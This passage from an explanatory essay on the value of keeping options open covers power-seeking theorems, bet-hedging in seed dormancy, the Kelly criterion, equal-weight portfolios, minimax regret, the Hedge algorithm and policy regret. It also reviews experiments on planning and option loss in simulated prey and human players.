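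Turner objected in a comment that an optimal policy could be stored as a table with an action for every state. The table can't get better at planning, yet optimal policies still tend to stay alive and seek power. Another commenter replied that the proposal defines planning broadly enough to cover anything that acts like a planner, including the table.

The reply saves the proposal by weakening its claim. If a lookup table can "plan better" by moving to a richer state, then planning better just means being better placed to reach the goal, and the proposal's proponents concede that their claim is close to true by definition. Turner's objection seems right about perfect agents, whose reasons for wanting resources have nothing to do with thinking. The proposal is more informative about limited agents, because an extra hour or a better map can change which plan they find. It also needs a stopping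 rule, since an agent that only ever prepares achieves nothing. Its proponents say that a planner should act directly on its goal whenever it can.

### What uncertainty and limited computation change

In the example with two doors, the agent knows everything and only the observer is uncertain. The agent goes right because it wants a particular room there, and the other two rooms are of no use to it. The result is therefore about where goals are likely to be met, and it gives the agent no reason to value flexibility.

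An uncertain agent does have such a reason. Suppose it doesn't know the rooms' rewards when it chooses a door, but will see them from the lobby. Going right is worth 3/4 per step on average and going left 1/2, so every such agent should go right, instead of three in four. The extra 1/4 is option value, so uncertainty strengthens the case for keeping options open only when the agent will learn something before it has to choose among them, as with the traveller's roads.

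Some options are useless to an agent with limited computation. Turner and colleagues note that some policy would have a person buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win. They describe a world with an astronomical number of actions. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right there are three final states, but two of them can each be reached by only a single action, and all the other actions lead to the third. With uniform rewards, a perfect planner would average 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that will never find the two rare actions can reach only one final state on the right and would average 1/2 there, so it has more usable options on the left. For such agents, they define a second version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows for each goal instead of the best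 possible one.

Chaos has a similar effect, because an agent can't make use of states it could reach only with an impossibly precise forecast. But an agent that can't work out a full plan also has more reason to want time, information and reserves, because it will probably later need something it hadn't thought of. So limited agents have the strongest case for keeping open the options they already know how to use, such as savings or a clear road back.

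## Hedging by spreading commitments

An agent sometimes has to commit before it can learn which course will work, in which case keeping options open doesn't help. It can still *hedge* by committing now to several courses, so that no single outcome is ruinous. For example, a merchant can divide a cargo among three ships, even if he has no news from the sea.

Suppose the traveller only needs to get a letter to the city and sends three messengers with copies through the junction town, each with orders to take a different road. The chance that at least one copy arrives is 0.936, the same as for a single traveller who can look at the roads before choosing. If fog hides the roads, the single traveller's chance falls to 0.6, but the messengers' chance is still 0.936. In clear weather, one messenger who was free to choose would do as well as three, so there would be no benefit in paying the other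 two. If the roads always open and close together, neither method improves on 0.6.

### Seeds that spread their risk

Suppose an annual plant can produce two types of seed. Each year suits exactly one of them, with equal chance. The suited type multiplies by 3 and the other by 0.2.

Growth multiplies from year to year, so one good year and one bad year together multiply a population of either type alone by $3\times0.2=0.6$. The constant yearly factor that would give the same result is the *geometric mean*, $\sqrt{0.6}\approx0.77$. In the long run, either type alone therefore shrinks by about 23 per cent a year, even though the *arithmetic mean* of the two factors is 1.6. If each plant instead makes half its seeds of each type, the population multiplies by $(3+0.2)/2=1.6$ every year, which is growth of 60 per cent.

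Over 20 years, a mix and a single type both average about 12,000 descendants per original seed. The mix produces that number every time. The single type has a median of 0.006 descendants per seed, and its average is high only because of rare runs of luck. It beats the mix about 0.6 per cent of the time.

The mix has to be renewed every year, and here it is, because every plant produces both types. If the two types bred separately, ten good years and ten bad years would leave each at 0.6 per cent of its original numbers. The types also have to do well at different times. If their good years were independent, the even mix would grow by only 11 per cent a year, and if their good years always coincided, the mix would shrink as fast as either type alone.

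Biologists usually reserve the term *bet-hedging* for strategies that involve a trade-off. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* defines it as raising the geometric mean while lowering the arithmetic mean. The even mix doesn't qualify, since its arithmetic mean is also 1.6.

A better example comes from Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, who modelled plants whose seeds can either germinate or stay dormant in the soil. In a simple version, which *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* sets out, a germinating seed produces $Y$ new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. A dormant seed survives the year with probability $V$. If good years are independent and have probability $p$, the long-run growth rate is highest when the fraction that germinates is

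$$g^*=\frac{pY-V}{Y-V},$$

provided this is positive. With $p=0.5$, $Y=10$ and $V=0.8$, about 46 per cent of seeds should germinate. The population then multiplies by 5 in a good year and 0.43 in a bad one, a geometric mean of 1.47. If every seed germinated, the arithmetic mean would rise from 2.7 to 5, but the first bad year would wipe out the population. According to *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, field research has clearly demonstrated this kind of bet-hedging in the desert's annual plants.

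### The Kelly criterion

The same mathematics applies to gambling. As *Non-genetic variability* (2020) explains, John Kelly observed in 1956 that when winnings multiply, the long-term result depends on the average logarithm of the returns, not on the average return. Suppose a gambler divides all their money among the horses in a race, betting a share $b_x$ on horse $x$. The horse wins with probability $p_x$ and then pays $o_x$ for each unit bet. Over many such races, the gambler's wealth grows at the rate

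$$G=\sum_x p_x\ln(b_x o_x).$$

This is highest when $b_x=p_x$, so the gambler should bet on each horse in proportion to its chance of winning. This rule is the *Kelly criterion* for a race in which the gambler bets everything.

If the bookmaker takes no profit margin, the odds imply a probability $r_x=1/o_x$ for each horse. The growth rate is then

$$G=D(p\,\|\,r)-D(p\,\|\,b),\qquad D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p_x\ln\frac{p_x}{q_x},$$

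where $D(p\,\|\,q)$ measures how far the probabilities $q$ are from the true ones. In the long run, as *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) explains, the gambler's growth rate depends on whose estimates are closer to the truth, the gambler's or the bookmaker's.

For example, suppose two horses each pay twice the stake, and the first wins 60 per cent of the time. A gambler who bets 60 per cent of their money on the first and 40 per cent on the second in every race gains about 2 per cent per race in the long run. If the gambler thinks the first horse will win 80 per cent of the time and bets accordingly, they lose about 8 per cent per race, even though they correctly identified the favourite. *Playing it safe* (2023) describes a similar effect in bacteria that switch at random between forms. Their long-run growth falls as their switching departs from the actual frequencies of the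 environments, and can become negative.

Hedging isn't always best for growth. If the first type of seed has its good year with probability $p$, the best share of seeds to make that type is $(3.2p-0.2)/2.8$, which reaches 100 per cent when $p$ is about 0.94. At higher values of $p$, the plant should produce only the first type.

### Whether long-run growth is the right aim

The main argument for Kelly's rule is that, over enough rounds, a gambler who follows it will almost certainly end up richer than one who uses an essentially different strategy. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that this doesn't make the rule best for everyone. Someone who cares enough about very large wins, or about losses, would reasonably choose a different strategy, however long the game.

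In the example with two horses, someone who cares only about their average wealth should bet everything on the favourite. After 20 races, this multiplies their money by 38 on average, compared with 2.2 for Kelly's rule. However, they have only about one chance in 27,000 of having any left. Someone more cautious, for whom wealth $w$ has utility $-1/w$, should bet only 55 per cent of their money on the favourite. Kelly's rule maximises expected utility in every round for someone whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth.

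Samuelson's objection seems right, because a strategy that is almost certain to finish ahead may not have the highest expected utility. The rule is still a sensible default for someone who reinvests their winnings many times and would find ruin very bad.

Biologists have a related dispute. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) objects that maximising long-run growth assumes an infinite horizon, whereas evolution and investment take place over finite periods. A small population may also die out before the long run arrives. Suppose one strategy multiplies a population by 1.05 every year, and another multiplies it by 4 or 0.28 with equal chance. The second has the higher geometric mean, 1.058, but if 100 plants use it, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the first four years will all be bad, leaving fewer than one plant on average. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival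 Probability* likewise finds that survival depends on both the average of the logarithm of growth and how much it varies.

### Equal weights against optimised portfolios

In the race, a gambler who split their money evenly would have broken even instead of losing 8 per cent by trusting a bad estimate. Investors face the same problem when they divide their money among assets. In 1952, the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to find the best trade-off between a portfolio's average return and its variance. The calculation requires each asset's average return and variance, and how strongly each pair of assets moves together, all of which investors have to estimate from past data.

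In *1/N* (a 2006 working paper, published in a journal in 2009), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared 14 such models with putting an equal share into each of $N$ assets. They used seven sets of monthly returns, including those of American industries, international stock indexes and groups of companies sorted by size. Each month, they estimated each model's inputs, typically from the previous 120 months of returns, then chose the portfolio and recorded its return in the following month.

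One of their measures was the *Sharpe ratio*, which divides a portfolio's average return above the risk-free interest rate by the standard deviation of that return. The table gives monthly ratios for three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Best weights in hindsight | Equal weights | Markowitz weights from past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the S&P 500 | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.079 |
| International indexes | 0.209 | 0.128 | −0.072 |
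| Company groups and four market factors | 0.536 | 0.175 | −0.003 |

Optimisation would have helped a great deal if investors had known the right inputs, but errors in estimating them outweighed the gain. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal weights, including several designed to cope with such errors.

DeMiguel and colleagues use two nearly interchangeable assets to show how a small estimation error can distort a portfolio. Both assets have an average return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. But if an investor estimates the first asset's return as 9 per cent, the mean-variance formula puts 635 per cent of the investor's money into it, financed by a bet of 535 per cent against the other. Equal weights have some bias but no variance from estimation, because they don't depend on estimated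 returns. The simple rules that predict better than regression make a similar trade-off.

DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the basic Markowitz method would need to outperform equal weights. With figures typical of the American stock market, the answer was about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and more than 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. They regard equal weights as a benchmark for other methods, not as a recommended strategy. Optimisation does better when there are few assets and plenty of data, and when the best portfolio is much better than the equally weighted one.

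Some later researchers argued that the comparison was unfair to optimisation. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in 2010 that the poor results came from estimating average returns from short samples, and that optimised portfolios did better with more sensible estimates. In 2012, Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek argued that the study's design had pushed the optimised portfolios towards extreme risks.

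Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023. They again found no strategy that beat equal weights on every dataset and measure. But the original strategies had significantly higher Sharpe ratios than equal weights in 19 cases, compared with 5 in the first study. They attribute the increase to more volatile markets. They counted results significant at the 10 per cent level, so about seven of the 72 comparisons could have come out this way by chance.

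They also let the models use all the earlier data instead of only the last 120 months. The basic Markowitz method then beat equal weights on the industry data, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.39 against 0.22, but did worse on the S&P sectors, with 0.12 against 0.22. The evidence supports starting with equal weights when data are scarce, but it does not show that optimisation is useless.

### Minimax regret

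An agent with no reliable probabilities can't use Kelly's rule or Markowitz's formula. One alternative, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is to minimise the largest possible regret. *Regret* is how much worse an agent did than a chosen benchmark. Here the benchmark is the best option for whatever turns out to be true:

$$\text{regret}(a,\theta)=\max_b u(b,\theta)-u(a,\theta).$$

The *minimax regret* rule picks the action whose largest regret, over every possible $\theta$, is smallest.

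Suppose a farmer must plant a field without knowing whether the summer will be wet or dry.

| Crop | Profit if wet | Profit if dry | Largest regret without millet | Largest regret with millet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Barley | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Millet | 0 | 8 | – | 10 |

The farmer should plant maize if only maize and barley are available, but barley if millet is also available. The farmer wouldn't plant millet, but its good result in a dry summer makes maize look worse by comparison. Herman Chernoff raised this kind of objection in 1954.

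The farmer can reduce the largest regret by hedging. When only maize and barley are available, planting 55 per cent maize and 45 per cent barley lowers it from 5 to 2.7. Adding millet as an option still changes the best split, to 27 per cent maize and 73 per cent barley, even though the farmer plants no millet.

Under minimax regret, a seed merchant could change what the farmer plants by offering a crop the farmer won't buy. That seems a poor way to choose, though a defender could say that the farmer really would regret not having planted millet in a dry summer. Expected profit doesn't have this problem, because maize is better than barley whenever the chance of a wet summer is above 5/11, whatever else is for sale. Minimax regret is therefore easiest to defend when the farmer has no basis for estimating that chance and the list of options isn't arbitrary.

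### The Hedge algorithm

If an agent faces similar decisions many times, it can keep its regret low without any probabilities. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) describes a gambler who keeps losing and decides to let some friends place the bets. The gambler doesn't know which friend will be luckiest, but wants to do nearly as well over the season as if that friend had placed every bet.

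Their algorithm, *Hedge*, works as follows for $N$ courses of action:

1. Give every course a weight of $1/N$.
2. Divide the stake among the courses in proportion to their weights.
3. Observe the loss of every course, between 0 and 1. The agent's own loss is the average, weighted by its stakes.
4. Multiply the weight of each course by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its loss in that round.
5. Return to the second step.

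The *learning rate* $\eta$ sets how fast the agent moves its stake away from courses that do badly. Suppose the agent splits its stake equally among three courses, $\eta$ is 0.69, and the first losses are 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent loses the average, 0.5. It then multiplies the weights by about 1, 0.71 and 0.5, so its next stakes are 45, 32 and 23 per cent.

Here the agent's regret is its total loss $H$ minus the total loss $L^*$ of the best single course in hindsight. To find a limit on it, we can follow the sum of all the weights. After $T$ rounds, the best course has a weight of $e^{-\eta L^*}/N$, so the sum is at least that large. A round in which the agent loses $h$ also multiplies the sum by at most $e^{-\eta h+\eta^2/8}$. Combining the two and taking logarithms gives

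$$H-L^*\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is large if the agent learns too slowly, and the second if it reacts too strongly to each result. The best compromise is $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, which gives

$$H-L^*\le\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

With 10 courses and 1,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 34, or 0.034 per round. With 1,000 courses, the limit rises only to 59. Freund and Schapire's original bound was looser, at about 70 for 10 courses. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues give the sharper bound in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) and note that it matches the known lower limit for the worst case.

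The guarantee holds for any sequence of losses, even one that an opponent chooses. A simpler rule, *follow the leader*, puts everything on the course with the lowest loss so far. In an example from De Rooij and colleagues, two courses take turns losing, so the leader always loses next. Over 1,000 rounds, follow the leader has a regret of about 500, while Hedge has a regret of at most 19.

Hedging is less useful when the world is more regular. If each course's losses come independently from a fixed distribution and one course is better on average, follow the leader soon settles on it and stops accumulating regret, while Hedge may keep losing a little because it still spreads its stake. De Rooij and colleagues therefore designed FlipFlop, which alternates between the two approaches. Its regret is at most a constant multiple of follow the leader's, and it keeps a worst-case guarantee similar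 to Hedge's.

Low regret doesn't mean a good result, because Hedge is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best course on the list. If all the gambler's friends lose money, the gambler will too.

### When one early choice decides everything

The bound compares the agent's loss with what another course of action would have lost in the same rounds. This comparison makes sense when the agent's choices don't affect later losses, but it can be badly misleading when they do.

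*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives an extreme example. If the agent starts with one particular action, every action loses 1 in every later round; otherwise, every action loses 0. An agent that makes the wrong first choice can't recover, yet its regret by the usual definition is zero, because switching to another action in any later round wouldn't have helped.

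Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret*, which compares the agent's loss with what it would have lost by following another course from the start. After the agent's mistake, its policy regret is almost 1 per round. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds in every environment of this kind. With ten possible first actions, the agent must choose at least one of them with probability 0.1 or more. If that action is the trap, the agent's expected total loss over 1,000 rounds is at least about 100.

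An agent can do better if the environment's response depends only on the agent's last few actions. It can then repeat each action for a while, so that the effects of earlier ones wear off before it judges the result. Arora and colleagues obtained policy regret that grows as $T^{2/3}$ for a fixed set of actions when the agent observes only its own losses. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also uses policy regret for opponents that respond to the learner's most recent policies.

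Irreversible choices can prevent an agent from learning to act well, even without an adversary. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a choice between two actions, one leading to "heaven", with a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other to "hell", with a reward of 0. The agent doesn't know which is which and can never come back. If it chooses the first action with probability $q$, its expected regret after $T$ steps is $qT$ if that action leads to hell and $(1-q)T$ if it leads to heaven, so in at least one of these cases the regret is $T/2$ or more.

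Spreading a stake still helps if the agent can divide it. A merchant with two ships could send one each way and be sure of saving half the cargo, but a lone traveller can't split up. The traveller could use Hedge's weights as probabilities for choosing a road at random, but would still take only one.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes an agent can recover from any mistake. But a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations and apply the answer to similar ones. Under certain assumptions, the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero over time.

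This takes much more experience when situations differ in many ways. If describing a situation takes $n$ numbers, the regret bound grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, which is $T^{0.75}$ for one number but about $T^{0.95}$ for ten. The agent also needs a mentor who already knows how to avoid the dead ends.

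## What people and animals do

People and animals usually have to act without a mentor or a computed policy. Researchers have studied what they do instead by simulating animals and by paying people to play games with a known best strategy.

### Prey that plan and prey that repeat

*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) compared two kinds of simulated prey crossing a grid to reach safety while a predator hunted them. The planning prey planned afresh before each move, imagining up to 5,000 future situations, which let it look about six moves ahead on a journey of at least fourteen. The habitual prey chose from routes that had worked for planning prey in the same habitat, favouring those with better past results, and followed its chosen route to the end whatever the predator did.

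The first habitat was open water, where Mugan and MacIver varied how far the prey could see. They ran 100 trials for each of the predator's 20 starting positions. Thinking further ahead helped the planner more when it could see further. But the habitual prey survived about as often as the best planner at every visual range, and neither survived more than about one time in ten. Nearly all the successful routes kept to the edges of the grid, so prey that already knew such a route had little left to work out.

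Mugan and MacIver also generated 200 land habitats, from nearly empty to very dense, where only obstacles limited the prey's view. Planning helped most at medium clutter, in habitats that resembled savanna, with open ground between clumps of cover. The prey could slip behind an obstacle or lead the predator the wrong way, but the safe route depended on what the predator had just done, so stored routes did much worse than planning. Dense cover had few ways through, so the successful routes were again alike and habit did about as well as planning.

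Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning became more valuable when vertebrates moved onto land about 380 million years ago. According to *A short natural history of mental time travels*, most of what a fish can see is already within striking range, and fish have extremely quick escape responses. An animal on land can see at least a hundred times further, so it has time to compare routes.

The simulation supports the narrower conclusion that planning would have been useful in such places. The planner also had advantages, including a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves. The predator itself did not plan. A more serious weakness is that the habitual prey followed a fixed plan and couldn't react, while the planner replanned at every step. Part of the planner's advantage may therefore have come from seeing where the predator was. A fairer opponent would have been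 a policy such as "if you see the predator, get behind the nearest obstacle", which doesn't require thinking ahead. Without that comparison, we can't say how much of the benefit came from planning.

### Two goals and a deadline

People can both plan and follow simple rules, so it is hard to tell which they are doing. In *Dynamic integration of forward planning and heuristic preferences during multiple goal pursuit*, Ott, Marković and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the two with a game. Each of 89 people played 60 rounds of 15 steps, collecting A-points and B-points. Ending a round with at least ten points of one type earned 5 cents, and at least ten of both earned 10 cents.

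At each step the player accepted or refused a random offer. Half the offers added a point. The other half exchanged a point of one type for a point of the other, and the player's responses to these revealed their strategy. A player with 8 A-points and 6 B-points who gives up an A-point for a B-point is evidently trying for both goals, while one who makes the opposite exchange is securing one goal first.

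Ott and colleagues used backward induction to find the best choice in every situation. On the first step, 42 per cent of people's strategic choices differed from the best one, not much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Near the end of a round, only 4 per cent did. But early choices also matter less, and a player who sees that two options are worth almost the same may reasonably pick either, so the drop doesn't by itself show that people began to plan as the deadline approached.

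They therefore fitted a model in which the probability of choosing the option that favours both goals is

$$P(\text{both})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta D+\theta)}}.$$

Here $D$ is how many more cents the player can expect from that option than from the other, assuming the best possible play afterwards. The number $\beta$ measures how strongly $D$ influences the player's choices, and $\theta$ is a fixed preference for pursuing both goals, regardless of $D$. For 74 of the 89 people, $\theta$ was clearly different from zero. Of these, 68 preferred to pursue both goals together and 6 preferred to secure one first.

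With the typical values, $\beta=1.82$ and $\theta=0.55$, we can work out how the mixture changes during a round.

| Part of the round | Average size of $D$, in cents | Chance of favouring both goals when that is better | Chance when that is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five steps | 0.12 | 68% | 58% |
| Last five steps | 0.89 | 90% | 26% |

Early in the round, a typical player favours both goals more often than not, even when that is the worse choice. By the end, the player's calculation of which choice is better usually outweighs this preference.

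Ott and colleagues conclude that people relied on a heuristic while the goals were distant and switched to planning when they were close. The evidence for a switch is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Their model uses the same $\beta$ and $\theta$ throughout the round, and a version with separate values for early, middle and late steps explained the data less well once its extra complexity was taken into account. In the model, the balance between the heuristic and planning changes only because more money is at stake near the deadline. Someone who planned fully at every step, but also had a constant preference for pursuing both goals, would choose in the same way. The data show that planned values had little influence early on, but this could be because people didn't compute them or because they didn't care about a difference of a tenth of a cent.

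Ott and colleagues acknowledge that their model saves no computation, since it calculates $D$ even when the preference determines the choice. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Juechems and colleagues in which people balancing two assets chose as though they were looking 7.5 steps ahead, when 20 would have been best. Planning fewer steps ahead is another way to save effort, and it doesn't require switching between two methods.

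The players earned 388.5 cents on average, only about 4 per cent less than the 405 cents that the best strategy earned from the same offers.

People may sometimes depart from the best strategy for reasons other than saving effort. Ballard, Yeo and colleagues (2016) found in *Departures From Optimality When Pursuing Multiple Approach or Avoidance Goals* that people pursuing competing goals departed from the best strategy in ways that fit *prospect theory*. According to this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give more weight to losses.

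### Making people pay for each step of thought

A person's final choice reveals very little about how they reached it. In a puzzle with only eight possible routes, a person can think about the stops in more than 2.7 billion different orders. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* introduced a task that makes some of this thinking visible.

In a later version, the player guides a spider across a web in three moves. Each of 16 places on the web hides a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, with all four values equally likely. The player can click on a place to see what it hides, beginning with the nearest ones, but each click takes three seconds. A click stands for imagining one step of a route.

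The first click raises the player's expected score by 3.75 points, before subtracting the penalty for the delay. Half the time it reveals a gain, averaging 7.5 points, and the player can go that way. Otherwise the player goes in another direction, where the expected gain is zero. If the first click reveals a gain of 10, a single click on another first step adds nothing, because that step can't be better. So the best place to look next depends on what earlier clicks have revealed.

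This makes planning itself a Markov decision process. The state is what the player has uncovered so far, and the actions are to uncover another place or to stop and move. Each click has a cost, and stopping earns the expected value of the best route found. Researchers solved this problem and compared the solution with people's clicks in four experiments. They also tested 48 simpler strategies, built from rules such as exploring the most promising route first, ignoring routes that start badly, or stopping once a route is good enough.

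People's clicks were broadly consistent with the optimal strategy, and no single simple rule described them as well. As resource rationality predicts, people used familiar heuristics where these worked and changed their approach when the researchers changed how gains and losses were arranged. But they also departed systematically from its predictions by tending to examine places in the order the spider would reach them.

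The main weakness is that clicking may differ from thinking. Every step carried the same obvious delay, and the screen kept a record of what the player had found. Someone planning a journey in their head has to remember the earlier steps and may not know what they would lose by thinking for another minute. The experiments therefore show that people can ration their planning well when they know how long each step will delay them, but not that they do so in ordinary life.

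### Making things that make other things

In the spider task, people know what they are trying to get. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) studied people with a much less definite aim in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, using records of 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with air, earth, fire and water and combine things two at a time to make new ones, such as lava from earth and fire. They can discover up to 720 objects.

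Players may choose combinations that seem likely to work, or the ones they know least about. If they are drawn to empowerment, they should instead favour objects they expect to be useful in many further combinations. Empowerment here is the number of things an object could help to make, a looser measure than the one in bits.

Brändle and colleagues found that players tried to make combinations that worked, but also favoured objects that would let them create more. This second tendency disappeared in a version of the game whose objects had no recognisable meaning, so players evidently needed their knowledge of the world to guess what would be useful. For example, someone who knows what people do can guess that a human will combine with more things than a puddle will. Artificial agents that estimate empowerment need such knowledge too.

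It is less clear whether players valued the extra options for their own sake, as Brändle and colleagues suggest they did. The goal of the game is to discover objects, and an object with many uses helps players do that. A player who thought two steps ahead and cared only about the size of the collection would also favour versatile objects. A better test would offer players a versatile object after telling them the game was about to end.

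### Doors that disappear

In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) studied people in a game where keeping extra options open meant giving up money for little or no benefit. Each player had 100 clicks to use in three rooms on a computer screen. A click inside a room paid a few cents, while a click on a door moved the player to another room but paid nothing. For half the players, the doors always stayed available. For the rest, a door shrank with every click made elsewhere and disappeared permanently after 15 such clicks.

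In the first experiment, with 157 people, all three rooms paid 3 cents per click on average. The best strategy was to choose one and stay there. Players whose doors were permanent switched rooms 7.5 times on average, and those whose doors could disappear switched 16.7 times. About 14 switches, one every seven clicks, would have kept all three doors open for the whole game. The first group earned 8 per cent less than they would have by staying in one room, and the second group earned 14 per cent less.

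These players didn't know that the rooms were equally good, so some of their switching was sensible exploration. Shin and Ariely accept this, and they tried to rule out exploration as the explanation in a second experiment with 105 people. Some practised first, and others learned that the averages were identical and saw a graph of the payoffs. Both groups switched somewhat less than uninformed players, but the threat of losing a door still increased their switching by about as much as it did for uninformed players.

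In a third experiment, with 86 people, every switch used up a click, and some players also paid a fee of 3 cents per switch. Across both groups, players threatened with losing doors switched 13.3 times on average, compared with 5.4 for those whose doors were permanent. Players who paid the fee switched less than those who didn't (6.7 times against 10.8), but this difference was not quite statistically significant, and the fee did not clearly change the effect of the threat. The payoffs listed for this experiment average 10 cents per click, so the fee would have raised the cost of switching by less than a third, although Shin and Ariely describe it as doubling the cost.

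The fourth test, with 91 people, was the most informative. The rooms now paid 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents on average, and some players could bring back a door that had disappeared.

| What happens to a neglected door | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| It stays open | 6.1 |
| It disappears for good | 12.8 |
| It disappears, but the player can restore it for free | 10.4 |
| It disappears, but the player can restore it for 6 cents | 13.0 |
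| It disappears, but the player can restore it for 30 cents | 12.1 |

Players who could restore vanished doors for free still switched far more often than players with permanent doors. A desire to be able to choose later should not have caused this, because they gave up nothing by letting a door vanish. Shin and Ariely conclude that people's dislike of seeing an option disappear matters more than a desire for flexibility. With only about 18 people in each condition, the experiment can't rule out a smaller effect of flexibility. Some players may also not have trusted the restore button until they had used it.

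### How well the result has held up

Later experiments have repeatedly found the basic effect, but its size depends on the options. In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. When all the rooms were equally good and neglected doors disappeared, people typically kept four to six doors open to the end. When the rooms gave 1, 3 or 5 points on average, people kept one to three doors open and mostly abandoned the bad ones. Each condition had only eight people, whose play varied widely, but the contrast suggests that people find it hardest to give up options when they can't tell which is better.

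To test whether people's expectations matter, Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, had 63 students play slot machines in three casinos. They told the students that with longer play, machines paid less in one casino, more in another and the same in the third. None of the machines actually changed in this way. In the casino described as stable, the threat of losing rooms raised the average number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9. The increase was much larger where students expected payouts to fall, which is where a spare room would be most useful.

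Neth and colleagues argue that keeping options open is ecologically rational, meaning that it suits the environments people usually face. A berry patch runs out, so an animal that has lost its other patches will go hungry. But the threat of losing options also increased switching in the casino where machines supposedly improved with use, even though switching there would have been a mistake. Neth and colleagues reply that real options are seldom guaranteed not to get worse.

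*Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task* (Navarro, Tran and Baz, 2018) reports the largest of these tests, with 400 people in one experiment and 300 in another. Each player had six options and 50 clicks. For some players the options' average payoffs stayed fixed, and for others they drifted slowly or quickly. Navarro and colleagues compared the players with a statistical learner that keeps a running estimate of each option's value and chooses each option in proportion to its chance of being the best.

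The learner predicted people's choices very well when options were permanent. When options could disappear, people finished with three or four still open, while the learner kept only one or two. People also made worse choices under that condition. In the first experiment, where payoffs were fixed, they picked one of the two best options 82 per cent of the time at the end, compared with 96 per cent when options were permanent. The learner isn't a perfect standard, because it takes no account of disappearing options and so never acts to keep one open. But people usually earned less than it did, so their extra caution didn't increase their earnings.

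### A mistake, or a good rule in the wrong place

In Navarro and colleagues' first experiment, people kept slightly more options open when payoffs changed faster, as expected if they were responding to uncertainty about the future. The average number of options available over the game rose from 4.6 with fixed payoffs to 5.2 with fast change. The second experiment, in which one option could come to pay far more than the others, showed no clear pattern. Uncertainty therefore seems to explain part of the behaviour, but it can't explain why people with fixed payoffs and plenty of experience kept options they had no use for.

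People seemed to respond to the countdown by following a simple rule more than by calculating. Each option showed how many clicks remained before it would disappear, starting from 15. Compared with the learner, people were more drawn to an option as its number fell, and this attraction grew steadily from the start. People treated an option with 11 clicks left as more urgent than one with 15, even though it was in no more immediate danger of disappearing.

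Most plausibly, people follow a rule such as "don't let an option go for good if you can easily save it". In the door games this is an error, since it costs money and gains nothing, but it may work well elsewhere. A student who stops attending mathematics classes, or someone who stops answering a friend's letters, may not be able to reverse the decision later, and they know the value of what they are losing less exactly than Shin and Ariely's informed players did. The rule also explains the result when doors could be restored for free, if seeing a door disappear is enough to trigger it.

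To support this explanation, someone would have to measure how often people's real options disappear for good and how often people later need them, which the door experiments don't do. Players in Navarro and colleagues' experiments did learn somewhat, keeping fewer options in their third game than in their first, but they still kept more than the learner.

Navarro and colleagues also suggest that people who know they can't plan far ahead may keep more options than they can see a use for, as a hedge against their limited foresight. Keeping those options would then be sensible for a poor planner, even where a perfect planner would let them go. If this is right, people who plan further ahead should be more willing to give up options, but none of these experiments tested that.
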